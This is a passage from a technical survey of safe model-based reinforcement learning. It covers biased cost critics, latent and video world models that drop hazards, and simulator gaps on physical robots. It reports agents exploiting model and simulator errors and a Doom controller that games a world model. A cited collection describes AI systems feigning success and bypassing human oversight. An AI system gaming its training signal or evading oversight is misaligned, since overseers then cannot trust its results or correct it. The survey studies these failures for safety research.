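$$\frac{0.001}{\ell^2+0.001},$$

which is 1 for an identical state, about 0.09 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.001 at a distance of 1. The extra cost is the square root of the sum of these contributions, rescaled to keep training stable. The algorithm multiplies it by an adjustable weight and adds it to the critic's target. The weight rises when the critic's estimate is below the cost measured on recent trajectories and falls when the estimate is above it. The weight also shrinks over time, so that the critic can converge to the true cost.

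Gao, Ding and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. They used a budget of 25 and ran each method six times for 10 million steps. MICE exceeded the budget less than earlier methods, with similar or better reward, and the researchers report no budget violations during training on the running tasks. They give learning curves but no table of costs, so the size of the improvement is hard to state precisely.

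They also tried replacing the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The constants reduced reward, and a constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than a constant of 3, so adding more cost everywhere does not reliably make a policy safer. In another comparison on two navigation tasks, training two critics and using the higher estimate reduced the bias but did not remove it. The researchers attribute the remaining bias to correlation between the two networks.

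The paper's guarantee is much weaker than its experimental results. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest average change in expected remaining cost that the new policy's actions cause in any state. With the experiments' settings, the theorem guarantees only that the real cost exceeds the budget by at most $1{,}400\,\epsilon$ minus the expected total of the extra cost. For $\epsilon=0.1$, the first term is 140, more than five times the budget. The proof also assumes that the critic's estimates of remaining cost are correct.

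None of these experiments used a learned dynamics model, so they are evidence about cost critics in general. A critic trained on a world model's rollouts could have the same bias on top of any errors in the rollouts, but the study did not test this. The measured gap does not establish its cause either, because a critic that has not yet learned about rare violations would also underestimate costs.

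### Planning with a learned violation signal

*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies robots that must learn both the dynamics and the constraint. Their only information about danger is a signal that is 1 when the robot enters a hazard or touches a fragile object, and 0 otherwise. The method trains four or five neural networks to predict the next state and a classifier made of decision trees to predict whether that state violates the constraint.

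The planner samples 500 action sequences, each eight steps long, and rolls each one out in every dynamics model. It averages the predicted reward over the models but uses the highest cost that any model predicts at each step, so a violation in one model rules out the sequence. From the remaining sequences, it keeps the 12 with the highest reward and samples new ones near them. If every sequence contains a predicted violation, it keeps the 12 with the lowest cost. It repeats this for up to eight rounds before each action.

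The researchers compared this with two other planners that used the same types of learned model. The table shows the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Worst-case planner | Standard cross-entropy planner | Random-sampling planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, harder | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car robot, easier | 7 | 104 | 139 |
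| Car robot, harder | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The worst-case planner had 62% to 93% fewer violations than the better of the other two planners on each task, with slightly lower reward. All three planners used the same type of violation classifier, so the improvement came from how the planner used the predictions. Taking the worst case over several dynamics models protects against errors in the robot's predicted position, but it doesn't help if the single classifier labels a dangerous position as safe, even when the models predict that position correctly.

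The classifier's task was also fairly easy because it received the obstacles' relative coordinates instead of a camera image, but it still needed examples of violations. Jayant and Bhatnagar note that the implementation begins with many episodes of random actions, which would be risky on a real robot. Liu and colleagues themselves recommend collecting unsafe data in a simulator or using historical records.

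### Missing data and selection

A cost estimate can be too low because the data contain no similar violation, or because optimization picked an action with an unusually low estimate. A second critic trained on separately collected trips can help distinguish these causes. Suppose ten actions each have a real remaining cost of 30, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest estimate averages about 22. If the second critic is unbiased and its errors are independent of the first's, its estimate for the chosen action averages 30, because its errors did not influence the choice. But if neither set of trips includes a glass door, both critics may predict almost no cost for driving into one.

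Wu and colleagues use an ensemble of critics to make the cost estimate deliberately high. Their estimate is

$$\text{mean}+k\times\text{standard deviation},$$

where $k$ sets the amount of caution. If five critics estimate 22, 23, 24, 25 and 26, the mean is 24 and the standard deviation is 1.4. With $k=2$, the cautious estimate is 26.8, which is over a budget of 25. If all five critics return 0, the correction adds nothing. This kind of agreement is likely when the data lack violations, because Wu and colleagues train every critic on the same data and vary only the initial weights.

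In tests on a simulated hopping robot, the cautious estimate was above the real cost early in training, as intended. On a navigation task where costs were rare, the estimate was not above the real cost, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of learning from so few violations.

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) also found that their critics underestimated cost early in training on navigation tasks, and the policies exceeded the cost budget. Changing how the agent explored made little difference. They conclude that underestimation is the main bottleneck when costs are rare. They suggest, but did not test, training more often on informative past experience.

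*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to estimate the probability of failure and restricts the policy to actions whose estimated probability is below a threshold. Even with the threshold set to 0, the agent sometimes failed, which the paper attributes mainly to the critic's errors early in training.

### The price of caution

The simplest response to class imbalance is to give recorded violations more weight in training. If each violation counts $w$ times, a classifier that would have predicted a probability $p$ instead predicts

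$$\frac{wp}{1+(w-1)p}.$$

With $w=100$, the model predicts about a 50% chance of contact when the true chance is 1%, so a 50% threshold rejects any state with more than about a 1% chance. Keeping the original weights and lowering the threshold to 1% would give the same boundary, though extra weight can also help a small network distinguish the dangerous states. Either method rejects a state with a 2% chance of contact, which means giving up 49 safe passes for every collision avoided. Neither method helps where the data contain no violations.

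A classifier can also treat states within some margin of its boundary as unsafe. Suppose the delivery robot is 60 cm wide and has to pass through an 80 cm doorway, which leaves 10 cm on each side. A 5 cm margin protects the robot if the classifier has put the boundary up to 5 cm too close to the door frame, but a 12 cm margin prevents the robot from using the doorway.

For critics, the amount of caution depends on $k$. When Wu and colleagues set $k$ to 0, violations rose significantly, and on two navigation tasks the algorithm never converged to a policy within budget. When they set it too high, reward fell. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same correction for learning from a fixed dataset and acknowledges that the correction narrows the set of policies the algorithm can choose.

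Some caution reduces performance without improving safety. Li, Kooij and Spaan tested several methods on simulated driving, including overtaking on a two-lane highway. In 2,000 test runs, one method had 97 collisions but failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds in 887 runs. Their own method had 99 collisions and no timeouts. Both methods used the same type of cost critic but explored differently. The researchers trained each method only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

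Caution can also make learning harder. Jayant and Bhatnagar observe that an agent exploring under a constraint collects less varied experience, which makes the dynamics harder to learn, and they found this effect stronger for a more complex robot. A robot may never collect the data that would correct an overcautious cost function.

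## Drift and exploitation in latent and video world models

A camera image contains thousands of pixels, most of which are little help in determining where the delivery robot can safely drive. Many world models therefore compress each image into a much smaller internal state, called a latent state, and predict how that state changes. A policy can then train on sequences of latent states without any images, but if the latent state omits a hazard, every later prediction will omit it too.

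### Inside a latent model

Dreamer, a family of algorithms that train policies in latent rollouts, uses a recurrent state-space model. Shmueli and Shperberg use the same design with one latent state per agent. For a single robot, the latent state at step $t$ has two parts. The first, $h_t$, is the memory of a recurrent network, which updates it at every step from the previous latent state and action. The second, $z_t$, describes what the past does not determine, such as whether a door around the corner is open. In Shmueli and Shperberg's version, $h_t$ consists of 256 numbers, and $z_t$ consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each.

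The model has two ways to estimate $z_t$:

$$\text{posterior: } q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t),\qquad\text{prior: } p(z_t\mid h_t).$$

The posterior uses the current observation $o_t$, which an encoder network first turns into features. The prior predicts $z_t$ from memory alone. Small networks called heads use the latent state to predict reward, cost and whether the episode continues. Another head, the decoder, reconstructs the observation.

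Training minimizes the heads' errors on recorded sequences plus a weighted KL divergence between the posterior and the prior. The divergence is small when the prior predicts what the posterior infers from the observation. Shmueli and Shperberg note that without a cost head, the training objective does not encourage the latent state to encode cost.

To train a policy, the algorithm uses the posterior to infer a starting state from a recorded observation. It then imagines the steps that follow without further observations and without the decoder. At each step the policy chooses an action, the recurrent network updates $h$, the algorithm samples $z$ from the prior, and the heads predict reward and cost. Shmueli and Shperberg add up the predictions for 14 steps and use a critic to estimate what comes afterwards.

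### How a hazard fades from the latent state

Without new images to correct it, an imagined rollout can lose track of a hazard. Suppose a person is standing beside the pillar, and each imagined step has a 5% chance of dropping the person from the prior's sample. After 14 steps, the person remains in only 49% of the rollouts. A policy that drives into that spot at the last step would hit the person every time in reality, but the model predicts a collision only about half the time.

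The latent state may also leave out a hazard that is clearly visible. Suppose a person steps into view on 1 step in 1,000, and nothing beforehand indicates when. If $z_t$ records the person, the posterior is certain of an event to which the prior gave a probability of 0.001. At a penalty weight of 1, this adds $\ln 1{,}000\approx6.9$ nats to the loss. Recording the person therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the heads' errors by more than that over the steps where the information is useful. A small figure contributes little to the image error, as with the small obstacle in the earlier example, so most of this reduction may have to come from the cost head. Shmueli and Shperberg reduce the pressure to discard information by splitting the penalty 80 to 20, so that it mostly moves the prior towards the posterior.

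Memory is another weak point. While the pillar hides the person, the images provide no training signal for keeping the person in the latent state. A model trained on 20-step sequences, as Shmueli and Shperberg's is, gets little training in tracking someone who stays hidden for longer. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the robot needs to know to choose a safe action. They also warn that hazards lost in this way are hard to detect, because the contents of a latent state may not be directly visible. An engineer could decode imagined states to check whether the person still appears, although a decoder can also produce a convincing image of an empty corridor.

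### The monsters that never fired

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a well-known early case of an agent exploiting a latent model. The experiment is now dated. Its model was trained once, on data from random play, and had about 6 million parameters, whereas recent video models have billions. But the paper reports the agent's scores both in the model and in the actual environment, which makes the failure easy to see.

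The task came from the video game *Doom*. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the agent has to dodge. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved if the average score over 100 attempts is above 750.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 attempts by a random policy. They trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers and a recurrent network to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. They then trained a simple controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model. An evolutionary algorithm varied the parameters and kept the versions that survived longest in the model.

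In early trials, the controller learned to move so that the imagined monsters never fired during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that the controller found these tricks easily because its input included the recurrent network's hidden state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

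Their remedy was to make the model more random. The recurrent network predicts a mixture of possible futures, and a temperature setting, $\tau$, controls how the model samples from them. The usual method raises each future's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a monster has a 5% chance of firing at each step, that chance becomes practically zero at $\tau=0.1$, 0.3% at $\tau=0.5$ and 7% at $\tau=1.15$. A higher temperature also adds noise to each predicted future.

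Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures. The "virtual" score is from the model and the "actual" score is from the game, averaged over 100 attempts. The number after each ± is the spread.

| Temperature | Virtual score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
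| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller was almost perfect in the model but slightly worse than random play in the game. According to a longer version of the paper, at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters failed to fire no matter what the agent did. Unlike the trick in the early trials, this failure didn't require the controller to search for a favourable error. The hazard was missing from the whole model, so every policy looked safe and the controller had no reason to learn to dodge.

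Randomness brought the fireballs back and made tricks unreliable, since a trick that depends on an exact sequence of latent states fails if the next state is unpredictable. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game, so the controller scored higher in the game than in the model. At 1.30, the agent sometimes died in the model whatever it did, which made it harder to learn anything. Its score in the actual game fell to 753, though it varied much less between attempts.

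The virtual scores are no help in choosing the temperature, because they were highest at 0.10, where the actual score was lowest. Only tests in the game showed that 1.15 worked best. A robot would have to run such tests in the real corridor, where a bad temperature could cause collisions. Adjusting the temperature also won't reliably produce a hazard that the model never learned, because it mainly changes how the model samples from the futures it already represents.

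### Adding cost to latent training

Two later methods train agents in latent rollouts under a cost limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022) describes LAMBDA, which estimates reward and cost from imagined sequences and adjusts a separate Lagrange multiplier for each constraint. Shmueli and Shperberg describe LAMBDA as pessimistic about cost because it accounts for the model's uncertainty.

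*SafeDreamer* (2023) adds a cost predictor, a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier to Dreamer. In each round of training, the algorithm updates the world model on recorded sequences, generates latent rollouts from the states in those sequences, and uses the rollouts to update the policy and the reward and cost critics. It also updates the multiplier. The agent then acts in the real environment for an episode, and the algorithm adds the new observations, rewards and costs to the dataset. The agent can choose its actions with the trained policy or by planning in the model. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) uses DreamerV3 in a similar way for driving, but learns from a fixed dataset that includes overhead views of the road.

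According to Shmueli and Shperberg, *SafeDreamer* uses imagined cost to set the multiplier when it trains the policy in imagination. If the model underestimates cost, the policy then incurs more cost in the real environment than it did in imagination. For example, if the model predicts only two-thirds of the real cost, a policy that settles at an imagined cost of 25 during training incurs a real cost of 37.5.

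### How far imagined cost fell below real cost

In October 2026, Shmueli and Shperberg measured this gap in 18 training runs. Three runs used a StarCraft map where eight soldiers fight eight enemies. The cost is the number of soldiers lost, and if the battle ends with enemies alive, the surviving soldiers also count as lost. The other fifteen runs used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with two agents controlling three joints each. Its cost is charged for every step above a speed limit.

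For the last tenth of each run, they compared the average imagined and real costs over 14-step windows. The model underpredicted the real cost in 17 of the 18 runs, and in the remaining run the real cost was almost zero. On the StarCraft map, it predicted a loss of 0.73 soldiers per window when the real loss was 1.08, a shortfall of 33%. On HalfCheetah with a budget of 25 and the standard multiplier, the average shortfall was 35%, but this figure is much less certain because the three runs had shortfalls of 68%, 23% and 4%. When the multiplier started at 1 instead of near zero, the shortfall on the same task was 67%.

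The comparison is approximate because the imagined rollouts start from stored states, while the real figure is the average cost per step over a whole episode. That average could hide a burst of cost within a few steps.

The researchers also used the exact formula for the gap described earlier to look for the source of the error. On the StarCraft map, the cost head's average error on recorded states was below 1% of the real cost. But in all three runs, the next states the prior predicted had a lower remaining cost than the states inferred from real observations, by 7% to 8% of the critic's estimate. This fits a model that assigns accurate costs to dangerous states but too often predicts less dangerous ones. On HalfCheetah, the estimated errors of the cost head and the prior explained only about a tenth of the gap, so its source is unclear.

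### Imagined or measured cost for the multiplier

Shmueli and Shperberg then compared ways of setting the multiplier. The table shows the average cost at the end of training across three runs per setting, with the standard deviation between runs. For HalfCheetah with the multiplier fixed at 1, the table uses the first of two sets of runs.

| Multiplier | StarCraft map, limit 0 | HalfCheetah, limit 5 | HalfCheetah, limit 25 |
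|---|---|---|---|
| Set from imagined cost | 2.49 ± 0.43 | 29.1 ± 48.0 | 87.0 ± 75.0 |
| Set from measured cost | 2.05 ± 0.42 | 18.2 ± 15.9 | 16.6 ± 2.0 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 ± 0.20 | 0.6 ± 0.3 | 2.7 ± 1.4 |
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 ± 0.95 | 473.7 ± 318.4 | 399.5 ± 381.3 |

On the StarCraft map, measured cost led to 2.05 casualties per battle and imagined cost to 2.49, and both methods won 95% of battles. The difference in casualties is about one standard deviation, so three runs per method are too few to show that measured cost reduces them. Neither method came close to the limit of zero. On HalfCheetah, only measured cost met the looser limit on average, and both methods missed the tighter one.

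The multiplier on the StarCraft map reached 0.54 with measured cost and 0.22 with imagined cost. Model error probably accounts for some of this difference, but the imagined cost would usually be smaller even with a perfect model, because it is discounted and starts from states partway through a battle, while the measured cost covers the whole battle.

The fixed multiplier of 1 did better than both on the StarCraft map and met both HalfCheetah limits. The policy was still training on the model's cost estimates, so those estimates must have been good enough to rank actions by danger. One reason they were good enough is that the algorithm rescales the cost differences between actions before it updates the policy. If the model underpredicts every cost by a third, the rescaling removes the error. It doesn't help if the model predicts a lower cost for a dangerous action than for a safe one.

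A fixed multiplier has to be chosen, and a poor choice can make agents too cautious. With a value of 5, the StarCraft agents learned to avoid combat. They won no battles, and because surviving soldiers count as lost if the enemy is still alive, they incurred the maximum cost of 8. At the looser HalfCheetah limit, the value of 1 made agents more cautious than necessary, and the two sets of runs earned 10% and 25% less reward than those that used measured cost.

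Agents trained in imagination also violated constraints in the real environment during training. On a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 25, the average cost per episode rose to 83 after 800,000 steps before falling to 17 at one million. Shmueli and Shperberg report that the agents accumulated more cost above the limit over those million steps than a method that trains without a world model.

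None of these tasks used camera images. Each agent in the robot tasks received a list of 19 to 31 numbers, so the experiments do not test whether a small object disappears when a model compresses an image. The researchers also did not measure how often the cost head predicts the steps on which a soldier dies.

### Scoring hallucinated video

Some world models predict the images themselves. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to improve a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. The video model, which has about 5 billion parameters, generates eight new frames from a reference image, the four latest frames and the next eight actions. The last four generated frames become input for the next prediction, so errors in the images can accumulate much as they do in a latent state. A separate network estimates from the generated images whether the robot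 has completed its task, and this estimate is the reward.

A policy can therefore earn a reward for a success that the video model made up. Chen and colleagues train another network to give each group of eight frames a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1. To create training examples, they generated video for recorded actions and compared it with what the camera had actually recorded. The comparison covers depth, motion and the similarity of image features, and the score also includes a measure of image quality. During policy training, the reward $R$ becomes

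$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

To test the scores, the researchers had people label 50 short clips, 18 of which contained hallucinations. Given one hallucinated and one accurate clip, the network gave the hallucinated clip the higher score about 94% of the time. Image quality alone did worse than chance, at 31%, so sharp images did not indicate a correct prediction. Wang and colleagues also warn that realistic video can hide physical errors.

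Across three groups of simulated tasks, the average success rate was 48.7% before training in the video model, 60.9% after ordinary training in it, and 63.7% after training with hallucination scores. Ordinary training therefore accounted for most of the gain. Compared with ordinary training, the scores raised success from 69.2% to 77.2% in one group and from 49.6% to 52.2% in another, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% in the third. A stronger penalty raised success in the third group to 66.2%. The paper is inconsistent about whether its main results use the same penalty strength for all groups or a separate one for each.

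Chen and colleagues also tested the policies on a physical G1 robot, which had to put a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand. The original policy succeeded in 27 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for an earlier method that doesn't use hallucination scores and 32 for the new method. The new method's three additional successes over the earlier one could easily be due to chance.

These experiments measured only task success and set no cost limit. A trial counted as successful if the object ended up in the right place, whatever the robot touched on the way.

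The penalty is also fairly weak. At the usual setting of $\alpha=0.3$, a completely hallucinated success still keeps 70% of its reward. The algorithm compares each imagined attempt with others in the same group, so if all the others fail, it still treats the hallucinated success as the best example to learn from. The formula also doesn't work for a safety cost, because multiplying the cost by $1-\alpha H$ would make unreliable predictions look safer. And if the person beside the pillar has vanished from the video, the predicted cost is already zero, so multiplying it changes nothing. An engineer would have to raise the cost of unreliable frames instead.

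### Repairing a model from comparisons

Lowering the reward for a hallucination leaves the video model as it was. RENEW, the method introduced earlier in which Bhamidipaty and colleagues ask which of two imagined rollouts is more realistic, changes the model itself. Let $\hat T(\sigma)$ be the probability that the model gives to a rollout $\sigma$. The method treats the probability that a person prefers $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ as

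$$P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\frac{\hat T(\sigma^0)}{\hat T(\sigma^0)+\hat T(\sigma^1)},$$

and adjusts the model to make the recorded choices likely. If the model gives a probability of 0.3 to a robot passing through a wall and 0.1 to the robot stopping, it predicts that people will prefer the first rollout 75% of the time. When they choose the second instead, training moves probability from the impossible outcome to the correct one.

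Bhamidipaty and colleagues have not yet applied this to video or robots. They tested it on small grid puzzles and simple control tasks, where each comparison covered a single step and a program supplied the answers. They found that whether the repair helps can depend on which comparisons are used. On a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 comparisons spread evenly over the starting states raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, because the model lost some of what it had already learned. The same number concentrated where several models disagreed lowered the error to 0.026. In 20-by-20 mazes, the advantage of concentrating comparisons was smaller than in 10-by-10 ones. With 1,600 comparisons, accuracy rose from 87.9% to 94.9% with the concentrated method and to 93.2% with the even one.

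The researchers measured prediction error and disagreement between models. They did not train a policy in the repaired models, so the results do not cover task success or safety.

People comparing rollouts can catch some errors more easily than others. In the *Doom* experiment, a person could easily have rejected a rollout in which a fireball vanished in mid-air. Monsters that never fire are harder to catch, because a monster that doesn't fire for one step looks normal. Comparisons could even make such an error worse. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the delivery robot 10% of the time. The formula recovers this rate only if people choose the rollout with the pedestrian in 10% of comparisons. If they always choose the more ordinary rollout, training pushes the predicted chance of a pedestrian towards zero.

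## Simulator error and violations on physical robots

A hand-built simulator also predicts the next state from the current state and action, but it uses equations of motion that an engineer wrote, so it can make reasonable predictions for situations that nobody has recorded. Those predictions still depend on which physical effects the engineer included and on numbers such as the floor's friction, which the engineer has to measure or guess. Roboticists call the difference between a simulator and the physical machine the sim-to-real gap.

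### How a satisfied limit becomes a breach

Suppose the delivery robot drives towards the pillar at 2 m/s and brakes when it is 40 cm away. (These numbers are invented.) Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The simulator uses $\mu=0.6$, so the simulated robot needs 34 cm and stops 6 cm short of the pillar. On a real floor with $\mu=0.3$, the robot needs 68 cm, so it hits the pillar at about 1.3 m/s.

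A delay can cause the same accident even when the floor's friction matches the simulator's. If the brakes respond 50 milliseconds late, the robot travels another 10 cm and needs 44 cm in total to stop. *SpotMicroAI project 2023* (2023), a student report, describes earlier work on Minitaur, a four-legged robot, that identified the delay between a motor command and the resulting sensor reading as part of the gap between simulation and reality.

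Other errors can break other limits:

| What the simulator misses | Limit | In the simulator | On the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The motor overshoots its target speed by 10% | Speed at most 1.5 m/s | 1.45 m/s | 1.60 m/s |
| A stuck joint needs an extra 1 N·m to start moving | Torque at most 5 N·m | 4.5 N·m | 5.5 N·m |
| The bumper is 100 times stiffer | Contact force at most 100 N | 55 N | 548 N |
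| The tilt sensor reads 2° too low | Tilt at most 15° | 14° | 16° |
| The arm bends 4 cm towards a wall under load | Clearance at least 2 cm | 5 cm | 1 cm |

The contact force rises tenfold because the peak force in a simple spring model is $v\sqrt{km}$, where $k$ is the stiffness, $m$ is the robot's mass (30 kg here) and $v$ is its speed when it touches the wall (0.1 m/s). The torque row involves static friction, which holds a part still until the motor pushes hard enough. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that accounting for this effect made a six-legged robot, SaturnLite, walk better.

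In every row, the policy leaves a margin smaller than the simulator's error. Training for speed tends to make margins this small, just as it pushes imagined cost towards the budget.

### Policies that exploit the simulator

A policy can also learn to depend on a simulator's errors. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2020) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The simulator let an agent apply a force to itself even when it was off the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could hold the box and move both of them. A physical robot could not do this because it would have nothing to push against. Some hiders also exploited the simulated contact physics to force ramps out of the play area.

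None of this violated a constraint. The game penalized agents for straying too far from the play area, but no rule prohibited riding a box or removing a ramp. The agents also never had to perform outside the simulator, so there was no real cost to compare with the imagined cost. If an engineer transferred such a policy to a robot, the trick would fail. A robot that then stayed where it was would fail its task without violating a constraint, but one that fell off the box might violate one by hitting someone.

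*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. It distinguishes systems that game the training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their training environment. One agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to feign success. This behaviour was unintended, but it exploited how the task measured success and broke no stated limit. Other systems bypassed human oversight on physical manipulation tasks. That is more worrying for safety, but it is a constraint violation in the sense used here only if the task assigned a cost to it.

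An "intended constraint" in that collection can be one the developers never wrote down because they thought violating it was impossible. A more accurate simulator would remove only some of these exploits, such as riding a box. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that minimizes visible clutter by hiding things in the wrong cabinets. It could do the same in a real kitchen. The cases were chosen for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often policies exploit simulators.

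### What an average over simulators can hide

Domain randomization trains one policy across many simulator settings, which makes the policy less likely to depend on any single setting. For example, a behavior that works at only one friction value fails in most training runs. But the usual cost constraint limits only the average cost over all settings, so a policy can satisfy it and still exceed the limit in the one environment where the robot operates.

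Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 25 and trains equally often on five simulated floors:

| Floor | Cost of the fast policy | Cost of the slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rough concrete | 5 | 4 |
| Carpet | 8 | 6 |
| Dry tile | 12 | 8 |
| Dusty tile | 20 | 11 |
| Wet tile | 70 | 16 |
| Average | 23 | 9 |

Both policies meet the budget on average, so training selects the fast one. If the real floor is wet tile, the fast policy's cost is nearly three times the budget. Requiring every floor to stay within budget would rule out the fast policy, but would give no protection on ice, which is not among the five floors. Methods that optimize for the worst case are provably safe but difficult to scale, according to As and colleagues.

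As and colleagues construct an example in which domain randomization fails for a reason other than averaging, even though every simulator is close to reality. An agent chooses between two actions. Each leads either to a state that earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state with neither. For example, the first action might reach the costly state with probability 0.51 in every simulator and 0.52 in reality, and the second with probability 0.50 in every simulator and 0.51 in reality. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$ and a cost budget of 50.49, the first action exactly meets the budget in simulation and earns more reward, so training selects it, but its real cost is 51.48. Changing how often the agent trains in each simulator doesn't help, because all the simulators share the same error.

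A wider range of settings may not help if the simulator leaves out an effect. As and colleagues trained policies for a simulated race car using a simple model that ignores the forces between tyres and ground, then tested them in a more detailed simulator that includes those forces. They widened the range of one throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the resulting policies still exceeded the cost limit.

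### SPiDR's bound on real cost

SPiDR, a method from As and colleagues, keeps domain randomization but adds to the policy's cost where the simulators' predictions differ. It builds on a version of the simulation lemma that measures error with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Unlike total variation, this distance stays small when a predicted position is only slightly off.

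Let $f_\xi$ be the simulator with settings $\xi$, such as a particular friction and mass. The bound is

$$C(\pi,f^*)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,C(\pi,f_\xi)+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_W(f_\xi,f^*)(s,a)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the average simulated cost. In the second, $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. The constant $L_C$ limits how fast the remaining real cost can change with distance between states.

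Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and moving the robot by 1 m changes its remaining cost by at most 10. If the simulators' predictions are off by 1 mm on average, the second term is $99\times10\times0.001=0.99$. A policy with an average simulated cost of 24 is then safe under a budget of 25. If the average error is 1 cm, the term is 9.9, and the average simulated cost has to stay below 15.1.

SPiDR adds a penalty for simulator error to the cost of each step, rather than using a single margin of this kind for every state. The policy can therefore reduce the penalty by avoiding states where the simulators are unreliable. If the penalty is at least as large as the bound requires, any policy that stays within the budget with the penalty included also stays within it in reality.

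### The disagreement penalty

Nobody can calculate the exact charge without data from the real robot, because both $D_W$ and $L_C$ depend on the real dynamics. As and colleagues replace it with a quantity they can measure in simulation. At each training step, $n$ simulators with different settings start from the same state, apply the same action and each predict a next state. The algorithm calculates the variance of each state variable across these predictions and adds the variances up:

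$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),\qquad v(s,a)=\sum_j\operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big).$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is variable $j$ of the next state predicted by simulator $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the amount of caution. A standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the penalized cost $\tilde c$. Some methods for learned models use similar penalties, but SPiDR creates its simulators by varying physical parameters rather than by fitting data.

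Suppose four simulators predict that the braking robot will be 10, 12, 14 and 16 cm from the pillar after the next step. The variance is 5 cm², or 0.0005 m², so with $\lambda=45$ the penalty is 0.0225. If all four predict 16 cm, the penalty is zero, even if the robot will really be touching the pillar. The penalty also adds together the variances of positions, speeds and angles, so it depends on their units or scaling.

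On their conference poster, As and colleagues call ensemble disagreement "a good heuristic". The paper gives conditions under which it is more than that. For any given state and action, with high probability,

$$\max_\xi D_W(f_\xi,f^*)\;\le\;C_1 v+C_2\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}}+\frac{C_4}{n},$$

where the $C$s do not depend on $n$ apart from logarithmic factors. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the KL divergence of the real dynamics from the average simulator, and of each simulator from that average. Running more simulators shrinks the last two terms but leaves $C_2\varepsilon$ unchanged. The divergence is infinite if something can happen in reality that the average simulator considers impossible, such as a skid in a simulator without tyre forces, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

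The proof also assumes that the state space is bounded and that the simulated next states always have some minimum spread. The bound on real cost requires the remaining cost to change gradually with the state, which may not hold for a collision cost. Finally, at least one policy must meet the budget once the penalty is applied, or the training problem has no solution.

In the example with two actions, the outcome depends heavily on $\lambda$. All the simulators are identical, so their predictions differ only by chance, and $v$ is almost the same for both actions, about 0.25. The penalty therefore acts like a smaller budget. With $\lambda$ near 4, only the safe action fits this smaller budget. A lower value lets the policy sometimes take the unsafe action, which puts its real cost over the original budget, and with a higher value no policy fits the smaller budget.

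### The race car and the Go1

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on the race car and the four-legged Go1, where ordinary domain randomization had met its cost limit in simulation but not on the physical robots. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles made of tyres. Whenever it was inside an obstacle's radius, it incurred a cost equal to its kinetic energy, so faster crashes incurred higher costs. It also incurred a cost of 1 for each step outside the arena. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 for each step in which any joint was in the outermost 25% of its range, because extreme joint positions can make the legs collide with each other.

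As and colleagues trained policies from five random seeds for each method, then ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. SPiDR met the constraint cost limit on both robots. Domain randomization's constraint cost was 6.2 times SPiDR's on the physical car and 26.1 times SPiDR's on the physical Go1. These ratios don't measure how far domain randomization exceeded the limit. When the researchers repeated the Go1 test with a different learning algorithm, domain randomization again met the limit only in simulation, while SPiDR also met it on the robot.

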